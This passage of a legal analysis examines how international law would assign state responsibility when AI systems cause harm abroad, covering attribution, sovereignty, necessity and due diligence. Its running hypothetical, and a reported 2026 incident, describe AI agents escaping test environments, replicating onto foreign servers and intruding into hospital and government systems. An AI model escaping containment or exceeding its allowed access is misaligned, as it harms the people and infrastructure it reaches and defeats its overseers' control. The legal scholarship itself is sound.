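Gaeta objects that the Articles do not require a causal link. Roberto Ago, who drafted the rules on attribution for the Commission, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causes. The test is whether somebody was performing a function of the state. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent. If the decision to switch on an air defence system is enough for attribution, it is hard to see why the decision to launch a more autonomous weapon would not be. She warns that states could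 otherwise blame software that nobody can explain.

Gaeta's reading is closer to the text and history of the Articles. It also gives armies a better incentive, because under Boutin's approach a weapon's owner might escape responsibility by making the weapon less controllable. But the practical difference is small, since neither Boutin nor Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds a "responsibility gap" for states that use military AI.

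Pacholska uses an example to show that the difficulty lies in establishing a breach. An army base has a gun system that detects armed people who ignore warnings. Villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection. In one version, the system marks them as a threat, human sentries wrongly confirm this, and the commander orders it to fire. In the other, the system fires without human approval. In both, the villagers are attacked by mistake and the attack comes from the state's forces. Lawyers have disagreed since before AI about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule against attacking civilians. Some think the rule is purely objective, while others, with some support from case law, think it includes an element of intent.

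A state could also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. Gaeta thinks a state could not easily meet these conditions. The defence is unavailable to a state that has assumed the risk, and a state has arguably done so if its army deploys a system it knows to be unpredictable.

The same reasoning applies to military software. Stuxnet, malware built to sabotage particular industrial equipment, spread well beyond its target. International Law Blog argues that this kind of spread is a foreseeable risk, so a state that releases such software without proper testing or supervision is responsible for the damage. On this argument, the state would also be responsible if an enemy tricked the AI by a well-known method, such as feeding it corrupted data, but perhaps not if the method were entirely new. This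 is narrower than Gaeta's position, because she holds that the state that launched the software has acted even if nobody could have foreseen the result. Foreseeability may still matter when a court decides which losses the state must pay for.

The organ does not have to be military either. If an agent escaped from a test by the UK AI Security Institute and damaged a foreign hospital, the decision to run the test would be an act of the United Kingdom. The UK might still argue that nobody had deployed the agent against a target. Gaeta's argument concerns weapons that a state launches in an attack, so it is less certain to cover a system that escapes before anyone has decided to use it.

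### A private company operates it under a government contract

A government contract alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. Viñuales, in *Attribution of conduct to states in investment arbitration*, treats Articles 4, 5 and 8 as main routes for attribution, and arbitrators in investment cases often have to decide whether a company with government ties fits one of them. Whether an AI contractor fits one depends on what the government has hired it to do.

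Suppose State A hires a company to run an AI system that decides which travellers may enter the country, and a statute gives the company that power. Border control is a function of government, so Article 5 applies. Under Article 7, State A is responsible for the company's decisions even if the company breaches its contract. The same would probably be true if the law authorised the company to disable foreign servers that were attacking State A. But if the company only translates documents for a ministry or hosts its email, it exercises no public authority, so an accident in the company's data centre is not attributable to State A.

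If no law delegates public authority to the company, State B has to rely on Article 8. That article applies if officials told the company to break into State B's port and the company's AI agent did so. Whether it applies is much less certain if they told the company to watch a criminal group's website and the agent went on to shut down the port. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The commentary also excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". The Commission had people in mind, but this description also fits an AI agent well.

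Gaeta points out that a state is responsible for the acts of a soldier who disobeys orders but may not be responsible for those of a disobedient contractor without public powers, a consequence Boutin overlooks. The difference arises because Article 7 covers organs and bodies with public authority, but not private persons who act under Article 8. For the contractor's acts, State B would have to show that State A kept effective control of the operation even while the contractor was ignoring particular instructions.

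When a government buys an AI system, the purchase is an act of the state, and the state has its own obligations whatever the seller does later. Boutin argues that a state must test the military systems it acquires for compliance with the law of war and human rights law, and that "wilful blindness" to how a supplier built them is no excuse. If State A bought an agent without asking whether it stayed within its instructions and then used it against State B, State A could not use the supplier's secrecy as a defence.

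### A private company trains it under ordinary regulation

OpenAI's agent was working on an internal evaluation when it entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. On these facts, its conduct is not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, an internal test of an AI model is not an exercise of governmental authority, and no available evidence suggests that American officials ordered the evaluation or directed the agent.

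Attribution under Article 5 would still fail if American law had required OpenAI to hold a licence and submit safety reports. The commentary on Article 5 distinguishes a law that specifically authorises a company to exercise public authority from one that merely permits an activity as part of general regulation. Without this distinction, a government would be responsible for the conduct of every airline and chemical plant it inspects, and it could reduce that responsibility by inspecting less.

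International law usually treats a company as separate from its owner, even when the owner is a government. In its commentary on Article 8, however, the Commission accepts attribution where a state uses its ownership or control of a company specifically to achieve a particular result. If a state-owned developer's agent escaped during a commercial test, ownership alone would not make the agent's conduct attributable to the state, but an intrusion would be attributable if ministers had used their seats on the board to order it.

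Under Article 11, State A could make the escape its own act afterwards only by both acknowledging and adopting the conduct, which requires more than approving of it. An apology, an offer of help or an official statement that the system came from State A would not be enough. Suppose that State A's intelligence service discovers the system inside State B's port, stops the developer from shutting it down and uses it to read shipping records. That would resemble the Iranian government's decision to prolong the embassy occupation, but an intelligence service would be unlikely to acknowledge the conduct publicly. State B would then do better to argue that State A was now directing the system itself.

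### The system has escaped and nobody directs it

In the running example, the system has copied itself onto servers in State B, and its developer can no longer stop it. No official or contractor is giving it instructions. Article 8 fits poorly because it requires control, which everybody has lost. State B could try to rely on an earlier time when somebody did have control, but that was a private developer. Gaeta's argument does not help, since it depends on a state official having deployed the system.

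Jaemin Lee, a scholar of international law, thinks that the law on state responsibility for AI systems is unsettled. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), by Rohit Gupta, quotes him as writing that state responsibility is "dependent upon the final conclusion of this question of the nature of AI". In Gupta's summary, Lee argues that AI systems may eventually escape human control so much that they need legal personhood, and that it would then be problematic to hold a creator or owner responsible for actions it neither knew about nor controlled. Lee also suggests that an AI system might count as an "organ" or "entity" if a state delegated authority to it.

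Gupta disputes both points. He argues that "organ" and "entity" in the Articles always refer to human beings, alone or together, so a machine cannot be either. He also argues that Article 7 covers commanders who exceed their authority and does not extend to a system that exceeds its mandate. But some official decided to deploy any system that a state uses, and Gupta thinks that decision is enough for attribution for now. For a rogue system, he would rely on the state's duty to prevent harm to others from its territory.

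Pacholska's proposal is close to Lee's suggestion. She would treat fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that can change their own rules of operation beyond a fixed framework, as state agents similar to organs. Gupta notes that Pacholska presents this as a proposal for what the law should be. One advantage is that Article 7 would then cover a weapon that acted against its instructions, just as it covered the officers who shot Caire.

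None of these proposals would help State B, because they all concern systems that a state has put to work. If the escaped system were a legal person, it would be a private one, and State A would be no more responsible for it than for a burglar who crossed the border. Personhood might even weaken State B's position by letting the developer and State A blame the system. The obstacle to attribution is the ordinary rule that a state is not responsible for private conduct, rather than the nature of AI.

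Pacholska reported in 2022 that many military experts considered fully autonomous systems pure fantasy, and Gupta wrote in 2024 that they did not yet exist. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 were not weapons, and people regained control of them, but they make it harder to postpone considering this kind of case. State B's remaining claim is that State A failed to prevent the harm, a failure that would be State A's own breach.

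### Does a violation of sovereignty require intent?

Even where attribution succeeds, State B has to identify a rule that State A broke. The obvious one is the obligation to respect other states' sovereignty. A state may breach it by intruding on another state's territory or by interfering with functions that belong to that state's government, such as running elections or collecting taxes. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, lists these two grounds.

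In her October 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem considers a government that uses an AI model to defend itself. Without the knowledge of those who deployed it, the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Nobody wanted the harm, and perhaps nobody could reliably have predicted it. Whether the government's state has violated its obligation depends on whether that obligation requires intent or some other state of mind. Van Benthem looks for the answer in governments' published positions on international law in cyberspace.

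A breach of sovereignty probably doesn't require intent. The general rules on state responsibility don't require it, and descriptions of the obligation usually refer to an operation's effects on another state. A military aircraft that strays across a border because its navigation fails has still entered foreign airspace. International Law Blog finds a similar emphasis on effects in the law on the use of force, where Australia, Estonia, France and the United States mainly consider the consequences of a cyber operation. But that is a different rule, and few governments have said clearly how they would treat an unintended breach of sovereignty. The related ban on intervention in another state's affairs is harder to breach, because a breach requires coercion and many lawyers think a state cannot coerce another by accident.

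Some governments deny that any such obligation exists. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that treating sovereignty as a rule gives a state legal protection from foreign intrusions, while rejecting or limiting the rule leaves it more freedom for its own operations abroad.

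Attribution also settles, as far as the known facts allow, whether the intrusion into the Medicare portal violated Australia's sovereignty. On the usual view, only states have an obligation to respect another state's sovereignty, so a private company's AI agent that breaks Australian criminal law does not violate Australian sovereignty unless its conduct is attributable to a state.

### Errors in self-defence

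AI could also lead a state to defend itself against an attack that never happened. Suppose State B's AI defence system mistakes a fault in State B's power grid for an attack by State A and disables a power station in State A. This act is easy to attribute to State B because its armed forces deployed the system. State B would have to argue that it honestly and reasonably believed it was under attack.

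The International Court of Justice has given this kind of argument little support. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which concerned American attacks on Iranian installations, it called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". State practice is less clear. In 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States defended the crew's decision and later paid compensation without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska warns against treating such payments as evidence that an honest mistake is lawful, because states pay on the same terms for obvious violations.

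If a state's mistake can excuse its use of force, relying on AI makes that excuse harder to assess. International Law Blog points out that states accused of unlawful force have often said they misunderstood or misidentified something, and that when a machine makes the error, there may be no human belief to examine. A court could instead ask whether the state had tested the system, knew how often it raised false alarms and gave anyone time to check them. A government that let an untested system decide whether it was under attack would have trouble showing that its mistake was reasonable.

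### What State B may do if attribution fails

Suppose copies of the escaped system are running in a data centre in State A and still attacking State B's hospitals. State B asks for help, but State A is slow to act. State B can always respond with measures that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. But it wants to enter the servers remotely and delete the copies. If sovereignty is a binding rule, that operation may be a wrongful act, and State B needs a justification.

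Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state comply with its obligations. Article 49 allows them only against a state that has already committed a wrongful act. Without this condition, any state that had suffered a loss could suspend its obligations towards any state it chose to blame, because every government is the first judge of its own case. The Commission warns that a state that is wrong about the breach acts at its own risk. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. State B should normally call on State A to comply before taking them, although it may act urgently to protect its rights.

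If the system's conduct is not attributable to State A, the attack on the hospitals does not by itself justify countermeasures under Article 49. State B would have to show that State A had breached a duty of its own, such as the duty to prevent the harm. State B could not lawfully take countermeasures against a third country where copies had ended up by chance and whose government had done nothing wrong.

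Necessity, under Article 25, is more promising because it does not require wrongdoing by anyone. A state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. In 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began to spill oil. After salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal argument, but no government protested, and the Commission cites the episode as an example of necessity.

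Deleting software from a few servers to reopen hospitals might meet these conditions. Patients' lives are clearly an essential interest, and State A has no essential interest in keeping the copies. The main obstacle is the requirement that deletion be the "only way" to protect the patients. If State B could protect its hospitals by disconnecting them from the internet for two days, it would probably have to do that, even if it were more expensive. Germany and the Netherlands have both accepted that a state may invoke necessity against cyber operations. A state that acts out of necessity may still have to pay for damage it causes, for example to other customers of the data centre.

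State B would find it harder to justify action against a developer whose system has not yet escaped. In 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the environmental dangers it feared were too uncertain. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The Commission's commentary is slightly less strict and allows some uncertainty if the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. Experts disagree so much about the likelihood of permanent loss of control that State B could not easily meet either standard.

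*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, 2026), a post on a blog about AI and citizenship law, discusses what international law says about using force to stop rogue AI. Necessity is unlikely to justify bombing a data centre in another country, because it cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, which include the ban on aggression. The state using force would need to rely on self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter permits "if an armed attack occurs".

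An attack that shut down hospitals for weeks and killed patients might be grave enough to count as an armed attack. But the International Court of Justice has described armed attacks in terms of one state attacking another, and in *Oil Platforms* it considered whether Iran had aimed its mines and missiles at American ships. An accident that nobody aimed at anyone fits that description poorly, even if the AI system was pursuing some goal.

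Several governments claim a right to use force against armed groups in another country when that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them, as the United States did against Islamic State in Syria. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes this as a controversial reading of the right of self-defence. Critics say it exposes a country to bombing for something it did not do. State B would have to stretch the doctrine further, from armed groups to software. The doctrine would not apply if State A was willing and able to switch off the servers. Destroying one building would also achieve little if copies were already running in other countries.

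## What courts have said about a state's duty to prevent harm abroad

State B can claim that State A's own legislature and regulators failed to supervise the developer. State B then does not have to prove that the escaped system acted for State A, and it does not matter that the developer is private.

In the Tehran and Srebrenica cases, the International Court of Justice found states in breach for failing to prevent harm by others. Iran was in breach even before Khomeini approved the occupation of the American embassy, because its authorities knew of the danger, had the means to protect the embassy and did nothing. Serbia was in breach because it had made no attempt to prevent the massacre. In July 2025 the Court took the same approach to greenhouse gases. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) accepts that a state may be responsible for failing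 to limit the emissions of private companies. The wrongful act is then the state's failure to regulate, so there is no need to attribute the companies' emissions to the state.

In the Tehran and Srebrenica cases, treaties on diplomatic relations and genocide obliged Iran and Serbia, respectively, to act. No treaty in force clearly obliges State A to contain software for State B's benefit, so State B needs a general rule of customary law. Courts have developed such a rule, mostly in disputes about pollution.

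### A warship, a smelter and a minefield

*La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024) traces due diligence to nineteenth-century law on neutrality and the protection of foreigners. In the best-known early case, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government, which hesitated until the ship had sailed. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships. The tribunal held that a neutral government must take care in exact proportion to the risks its failure would create for the states at war. Because Britain and the United States had agreed by treaty to apply a due diligence standard, the award is only weak evidence of what customary international law required at the time.

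Most accounts of the modern duty to prevent harm abroad begin with the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. Sulphur dioxide from a private company's lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000. In its final decision of 1941, it also limited the smelter's emissions and required the company to keep monitoring them. It held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing.

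Canada had agreed by treaty to arbitrate and to pay for any damage, so the tribunal had little reason to examine how carefully the Canadian government had behaved. It found few international decisions to rely on, so it drew on US Supreme Court rulings about pollution between American states. The award is good authority that a state is responsible for cross-border damage caused by a private company, but it gives much less guidance on what reasonable care requires.

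In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu in October 1946, killing 44 sailors. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them and could have warned the ships. The Court said that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

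*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies two conditions in the judgment: the state must know about the potential harm, and reasonable action must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing it. A state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew. But the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim usually cannot investigate inside another country.

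*Corfu Channel* helps State B because it protects the rights of states in general and does not require anyone to identify a culprit. Its knowledge requirement is a bigger obstacle, because State A's government might learn that a system has escaped only after it has reached the hospitals, whereas the mines were in the water before the ships struck them.

### Pulp mills, seabed mining and a riverside road

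In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between the two countries. Only one was built, and it opened in 2007. The Court held that Uruguay had breached a treaty on the river by authorising the mills before properly informing the joint river commission. But Argentina could not prove that the mill had caused harmful pollution or that Uruguay had failed to take due care, so the mill stayed open.

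In its judgment, the Court said that due diligence requires appropriate rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including over private operators, so a statute that nobody enforces is not enough. It also accepted that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity could seriously affect a resource shared across a border.

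A year later, judges considered a question involving a private company that wanted to use a new technology with poorly understood dangers. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, was sponsoring a company that hoped to explore the deep seabed for metals. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires private companies to have a state sponsor for such work. Nauru feared that an accident could cost it more than it could afford, and its concerns led the International Seabed Authority to ask the judges for a legal opinion.

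In a February 2011 advisory opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state sponsoring a company's seabed mining must adopt laws and administrative measures to make the company follow the rules. The state is not liable merely because the company breaks them. A state that has taken proper care owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay for all the damage, and the Chamber recognised that this could leave victims without full compensation.

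It also held that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves. A state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is uncertain. In general, poorer states must meet the same standard as richer ones, because companies might otherwise look for sponsoring states with lax rules.

The situation in the opinion resembles the running example in several ways, including that AI developers can also choose where to work. But Nauru had agreed to sponsor the company under a treaty that spelled out a sponsor's duties, whereas a government that merely hosts an AI developer has made no such commitment.

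In 2015 the International Court of Justice decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua was dredging the San Juan River near the border, and Costa Rica was building a road along its bank. The Court found that Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full impact assessment, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. The road did pose such a risk to Nicaragua, since it was nearly 160 kilometres long and earth from it could wash into the river. Costa Rica had started work without a proper assessment, and the Court rejected its argument that an emergency excused this. Nicaragua lost its claim that the road had caused harm, however, because earth from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment.

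In both river disputes, a state that could not prove significant harm still won on its procedural claim. These rulings would help State B if it learned, before the system had escaped, that State A had let a developer run a dangerous test without an assessment. State B would probably obtain only a declaration that State A had broken the law, as Argentina and Nicaragua did.

### Care and causation in the climate opinion

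The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states in relation to climate change. In a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the Court held that the duty to prevent harm covers global environmental problems as well as direct cross-border damage, such as smoke from a particular factory. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border damage. Advisory opinions are not binding, but lawyers treat them as strong evidence of existing law.

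The Court described the standard of due diligence for the climate as "stringent" and called for heightened vigilance. Its reasons were particular to climate change: the best available science puts the risk beyond dispute, and every state contributes to it and suffers from it. No report on AI has the same official acceptance as the climate science, so a judge could not simply apply the "stringent" standard to loss of control.

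Other parts of its reasoning are easier to apply to AI. The required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm, so a very serious danger may call for great care even if it is unlikely. States must look for the scientific information they need, which would make it hard for State A to plead ignorance of a risk it had never investigated. States are also expected to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk. Recommended technical standards, though non-binding, can help show what care requires. A widely accepted standard for isolating AI systems during tests might therefore become evidence against a government that let developers ignore it.

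The duty also requires more of a wealthy state with well-developed institutions than of a poor one, and a state that cannot obtain or act on the science may have an excuse. The Court added that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. It gave capabilities more weight than the Seabed Disputes Chamber did, but the difference hardly matters for AI at present, because the main host states are the United States and China.

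Some governments argued that nobody could trace climate damage to a particular state because so many had contributed. Others wanted the Court to presume a causal link. According to the United Nations text, the Court found neither position convincing. A state can breach its duty without causing any damage, but another state seeking reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own loss.

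The Court considered this test flexible enough for climate change. Scientists can often show whether greenhouse gases contributed to a heatwave or flood, and a claimant must then show how far a particular state's breach contributed to the claimant's damage. Other causes do not excuse that state. An injured state may sue one contributor without suing all the others. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum. The Court accepted that the causal link is weaker than in ordinary pollution cases, but said it is not impossible to prove.

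This reasoning would be most useful if AI systems from several countries interacted and jointly brought down a power grid. In the running example, only one system is responsible, and investigators might identify it fairly quickly from computer logs. Showing that proper supervision would have prevented the escape would be harder. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to act to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia's efforts would have succeeded. State B could likewise prove a breach and receive no money for its hospitals.

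### What the injured state must show

State B must first show that the source of the danger was on State A's territory or otherwise under State A's jurisdiction or control. This is easy to show if the developer has its offices and computers there. If the developer rents servers in State C, that state may also have a duty, because its authorities can order the owner to switch them off.

State B must also prove that State A knew about the risk or should have known. In the Srebrenica case, the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Environmental law now requires states to look for risks, but it is unclear how far this applies to computer networks. UNIDIR cites a 2021 report in which UN cybersecurity experts expect states to act once they are aware of wrongful activity or have been notified of it in good faith,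 but not to monitor everything on their territory. Governments disagree about whether even this expectation is legally binding. State A could reasonably monitor a handful of large AI developers, though not every computer in the country.

The harm, or the risk of it, must be significant. In its commentary on the 2001 Prevention Articles, the International Law Commission says "significant" means more than "detectable" but need not reach the level of "serious" or "substantial". Stix and colleagues use the term loss of control only for harm of at least $1.4 billion, which is far above this threshold. A one-day hospital closure would very likely meet it.

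State A must also have been able to do something useful, and its measures must have fallen short of what the danger required. The duty is one of conduct, so a system's escape does not by itself put State A in breach. If regulators inspected the test environment competently and the system got out through a flaw that no expert had foreseen, State B would probably lose. State B would have a much better case if State A had a law on AI containment but no inspectors, because *Pulp Mills* requires vigilance in enforcement.

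### Assessment, notification and consultation

Under the judgment on the San Juan River, a government must first check whether a planned activity might cause significant harm across the border. If it might, the government must ensure that a full environmental impact assessment is done before work begins. If the assessment confirms the risk, the government must notify the states that could be harmed and consult them in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm.

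This procedure works well for a road beside a shared river, because the government knows which state is on the other bank. But an AI agent that reaches the internet could damage computers almost anywhere, so State A would not know which states to notify before a test. The climate opinion suggests a partial solution. Since emissions also affect everyone, states may assess them through general procedures that cover many activities, provided they examine particularly significant projects individually. A host state could likewise use a general procedure for routine AI testing and require a separate assessment before a developer tests a system with unusually strong hacking abilities.

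After an escape, the affected states are easier to identify, and early notice can be more valuable than compensation. For example, a hospital that learns of an escaped system in time can disconnect its network. These duties bind governments, however, and State A cannot warn other states about an escape if the developer has not reported it. To meet the standard of care, State A might need a law that requires developers to report escapes promptly.

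### The 2001 Prevention Articles and software

The International Law Commission tried to set out the duty in its 2001 draft articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Like its articles on state responsibility, they are not a treaty. They apply to lawful activities, which would include most AI research. Article 3 requires the state where an activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. Other articles require the state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, have the risks assessed and notify states likely to be harmed. In an emergency, the state must notify them without delay and by the fastest means available.

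Almost all of these duties would help State B, but the articles probably do not cover its case. Under Article 1, they apply only to activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from economic policy, such as an interest rate decision that hurts a neighbour's exporters. According to its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality and the harm must result from that quality. A weapons depot qualifies because it might explode, but not because someone might later fire the weapons in a war.

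Training an AI system also has a physical side, since the computers use electricity and give off heat, but a hospital in another country shuts down because of the instructions the software sends to its machines. State B could reply that electronic signals are physical too, and that the Commission was trying to exclude economic policy and had no reason to exclude patients' deaths. A tribunal might accept this if the system had opened a dam's gates and flooded a town. It would be less likely to accept it if the system had frozen a port's bookings and ships had waited outside the harbour.

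State B would have a much stronger case under Article 2, which defines risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A nuclear power station falls within this definition even though a serious accident is unlikely in any given year. Permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system would be disastrous by any standard, so State A could not defend itself merely by arguing that it was improbable. Under the commentary, the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known about the risk. State B would not need unanimous expert agreement, but it would have to show more than an imagined scenario.

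If Article 1 excludes software, State B cannot rely on Article 2 directly. It could still argue that customary law requires weighing probability and severity together, as in the climate opinion. Article 1 limits only what the 2001 articles cover, and the customary duty existed before the Commission wrote them. But without the articles, State B would have to prove from other sources that duties such as advance authorisation and emergency notification apply to AI.

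### From the environment to other kinds of harm

Apart from *Corfu Channel*, the decisions that have shaped this duty since 1941 concern the environment. *Corfu Channel* protects other states' rights more generally, but it concerned a hazard that Albania knew about. The environmental decisions require governments to investigate uncertain risks, but they dealt with damage to air, rivers, the seabed or the climate. To win a case about a hospital network, State B would have to combine the broad scope of *Corfu Channel* with the stricter care that courts require for the environment.

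There is a reasonable argument that a state's duty to prevent harm abroad extends beyond environmental damage to harm caused by software. In the climate proceedings, most governments that supported the duty treated it as part of a general principle against harming other states and cited *Corfu Channel*. The *Trail Smelter* award also refers to injury to property and people. It would be strange if a state had to stop a factory from damaging a foreign orchard but could ignore a company whose software might close a foreign hospital.

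An analogy does not create customary international law, and the International Court of Justice has described the duty to prevent damage in other countries as part of the law "relating to the environment". In a lecture announcement, Ridings asks whether the Court has made possible a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or has treated due diligence only as a standard of conduct for meeting other duties.

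Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, is well placed to influence the answer. In 2025 the International Law Commission made her its special rapporteur on due diligence, so she prepares its reports on the subject. Her first report, published in spring 2026, reviews the history of due diligence and sets out questions for later work. *Due diligence in international law*, the Commission's guide to the project, was last updated in May 2026. It describes the project as work in progress and lists no drafts. The Commission debated the report in July, and governments discussed the Commission's wider work at the General Assembly in late October.

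The July debate showed that much remains unsettled. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned fellow members of the Commission against treating environmental law as a template for every field. He recalled that an International Law Association study group on due diligence had ended because it could not find a workable method for comparing areas of law. He also wanted closer study of when a state "ought to have known" about a danger, whether the duty depends on territory, and how a state's duties relate to those of private companies. On cyberspace, he observed that governments can be expected to know more as technology improves.

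Oyarzábal suggested that the Commission might separate three ideas. The no-harm rule would be the general foundation, the prevention principle would apply it to the environment, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance with that principle. On this view, the threshold of significant harm and the duty to do an impact assessment belong to the prevention principle. State B might have a claim even if the damage to its computers was fairly minor, but it could not assume that State A had to assess the risk before the developer's test began.

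## Common concern and obligations owed to all states

If the duty to prevent harm covers software, State B can complain about the damage to its hospitals. It is less clear who can complain about a system that has not escaped but could harm anyone if it did. Every government would have a reason to object, but none could show that its own people were in more danger than the rest of the world.

International law has two concepts for problems of this kind. An obligation *erga omnes* (Latin for "towards all") is one that a state owes to the international community as a whole, so any other state may invoke a breach. Treaties have also declared climate change and the conservation of biodiversity to be common concerns of humankind. This status makes an issue a legitimate interest of all states, even where its causes lie inside one country.

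### Suing without an injury

In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia, including apartheid. The judges split evenly, and the president broke the tie with his casting vote. The court held that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the people there.

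The Court changed direction four years later in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian electricity company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. Belgium lost because only Canada could bring a claim for the company. But the Court distinguished the duties a state owes to particular states, such as those concerning their investors, from the duties it owes to the international community as a whole. Its examples of the second kind were the bans on aggression and genocide and the protection of people from slavery and racial discrimination. The Court held that all states have a legal interest in protecting the rights involved because they are so important.

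The Court did not need this passage to decide the case, and for decades it was unclear whether a state could win a lawsuit on that basis. *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) showed that it could, at least under a treaty. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whose regime had tortured thousands of people, was living in Senegal. The UN Convention against Torture requires a state to prosecute such a suspect or extradite him, and Senegal had done neither. The Court held that Belgium could sue because it was a party to the treaty. Some of the people who had complained to the Belgian authorities were Belgian citizens, but the Court did not consider whether this gave Belgium a special interest. Lawyers call a duty that a state owes to all the other parties to a treaty an obligation *erga omnes partes*.

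The Gambia had even less connection with its case. In 2019 the West African country accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar replied that only a specially affected state could sue, and that this meant Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022). Any party to the Convention may sue "regardless of whether a special interest can be demonstrated", and the victims do not have to be its nationals. Governments often commit genocide against their own people, so in many cases no state could sue if a special interest were required.

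The final judgment came on 19 November 2026. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the judges found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar was responsible for genocide. They ordered it to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to give back or replace their property, and to pay compensation where that was not enough. The Court had never before ordered reparation for victims at the request of a state that was not itself injured, according to *Reparation for the Rohingya* by Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

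These cases make it much easier to imagine a government suing over a danger that threatens everyone. But Belgium and The Gambia each relied on a treaty that clearly prohibited what the other state had done, and no such treaty covers losing control of AI.

### Injured states and other states

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility distinguish injured states from other states. Under Article 42, a state is injured if another state breaches a duty it owed to that state individually. If the duty was owed to a group of states or to all states, a state counts as injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every state that has the same duty.

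State B is clearly injured when its hospitals close. If a developer in State A is about to train a system that might kill everyone, no state is specially affected, because all are in the same position. But if governments had agreed to stop training the most dangerous systems, one state's breach could remove the other parties' reason to comply, as with a disarmament treaty, and all of them would then count as injured.

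Under Article 48, a state that is not itself injured may invoke another's responsibility for breaching a duty owed to the international community as a whole, or a duty that protects the collective interest of a group to which it belongs. Fernandez (2025) asks whether such claims require a decision by the community of states, and whether the directly affected states should have priority. The answer to both appears to be no. According to the Commission's commentary, the words "any State" are there to avoid implying that states must act together. The Court held that the burden on Bangladesh did not affect The Gambia's right to sue.

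A state that is not injured can demand less than one that is. It may demand that the breach stop and, if circumstances require, that the responsible state give assurances that the breach will not happen again. It cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can claim reparation for the injured state or for the people whom the duty protects. The commentary illustrates the difference with a 1923 case about the *Wimbledon*, a ship that Germany had turned away from the Kiel Canal. France, whose national had borne the loss, sought and won damages. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the law.

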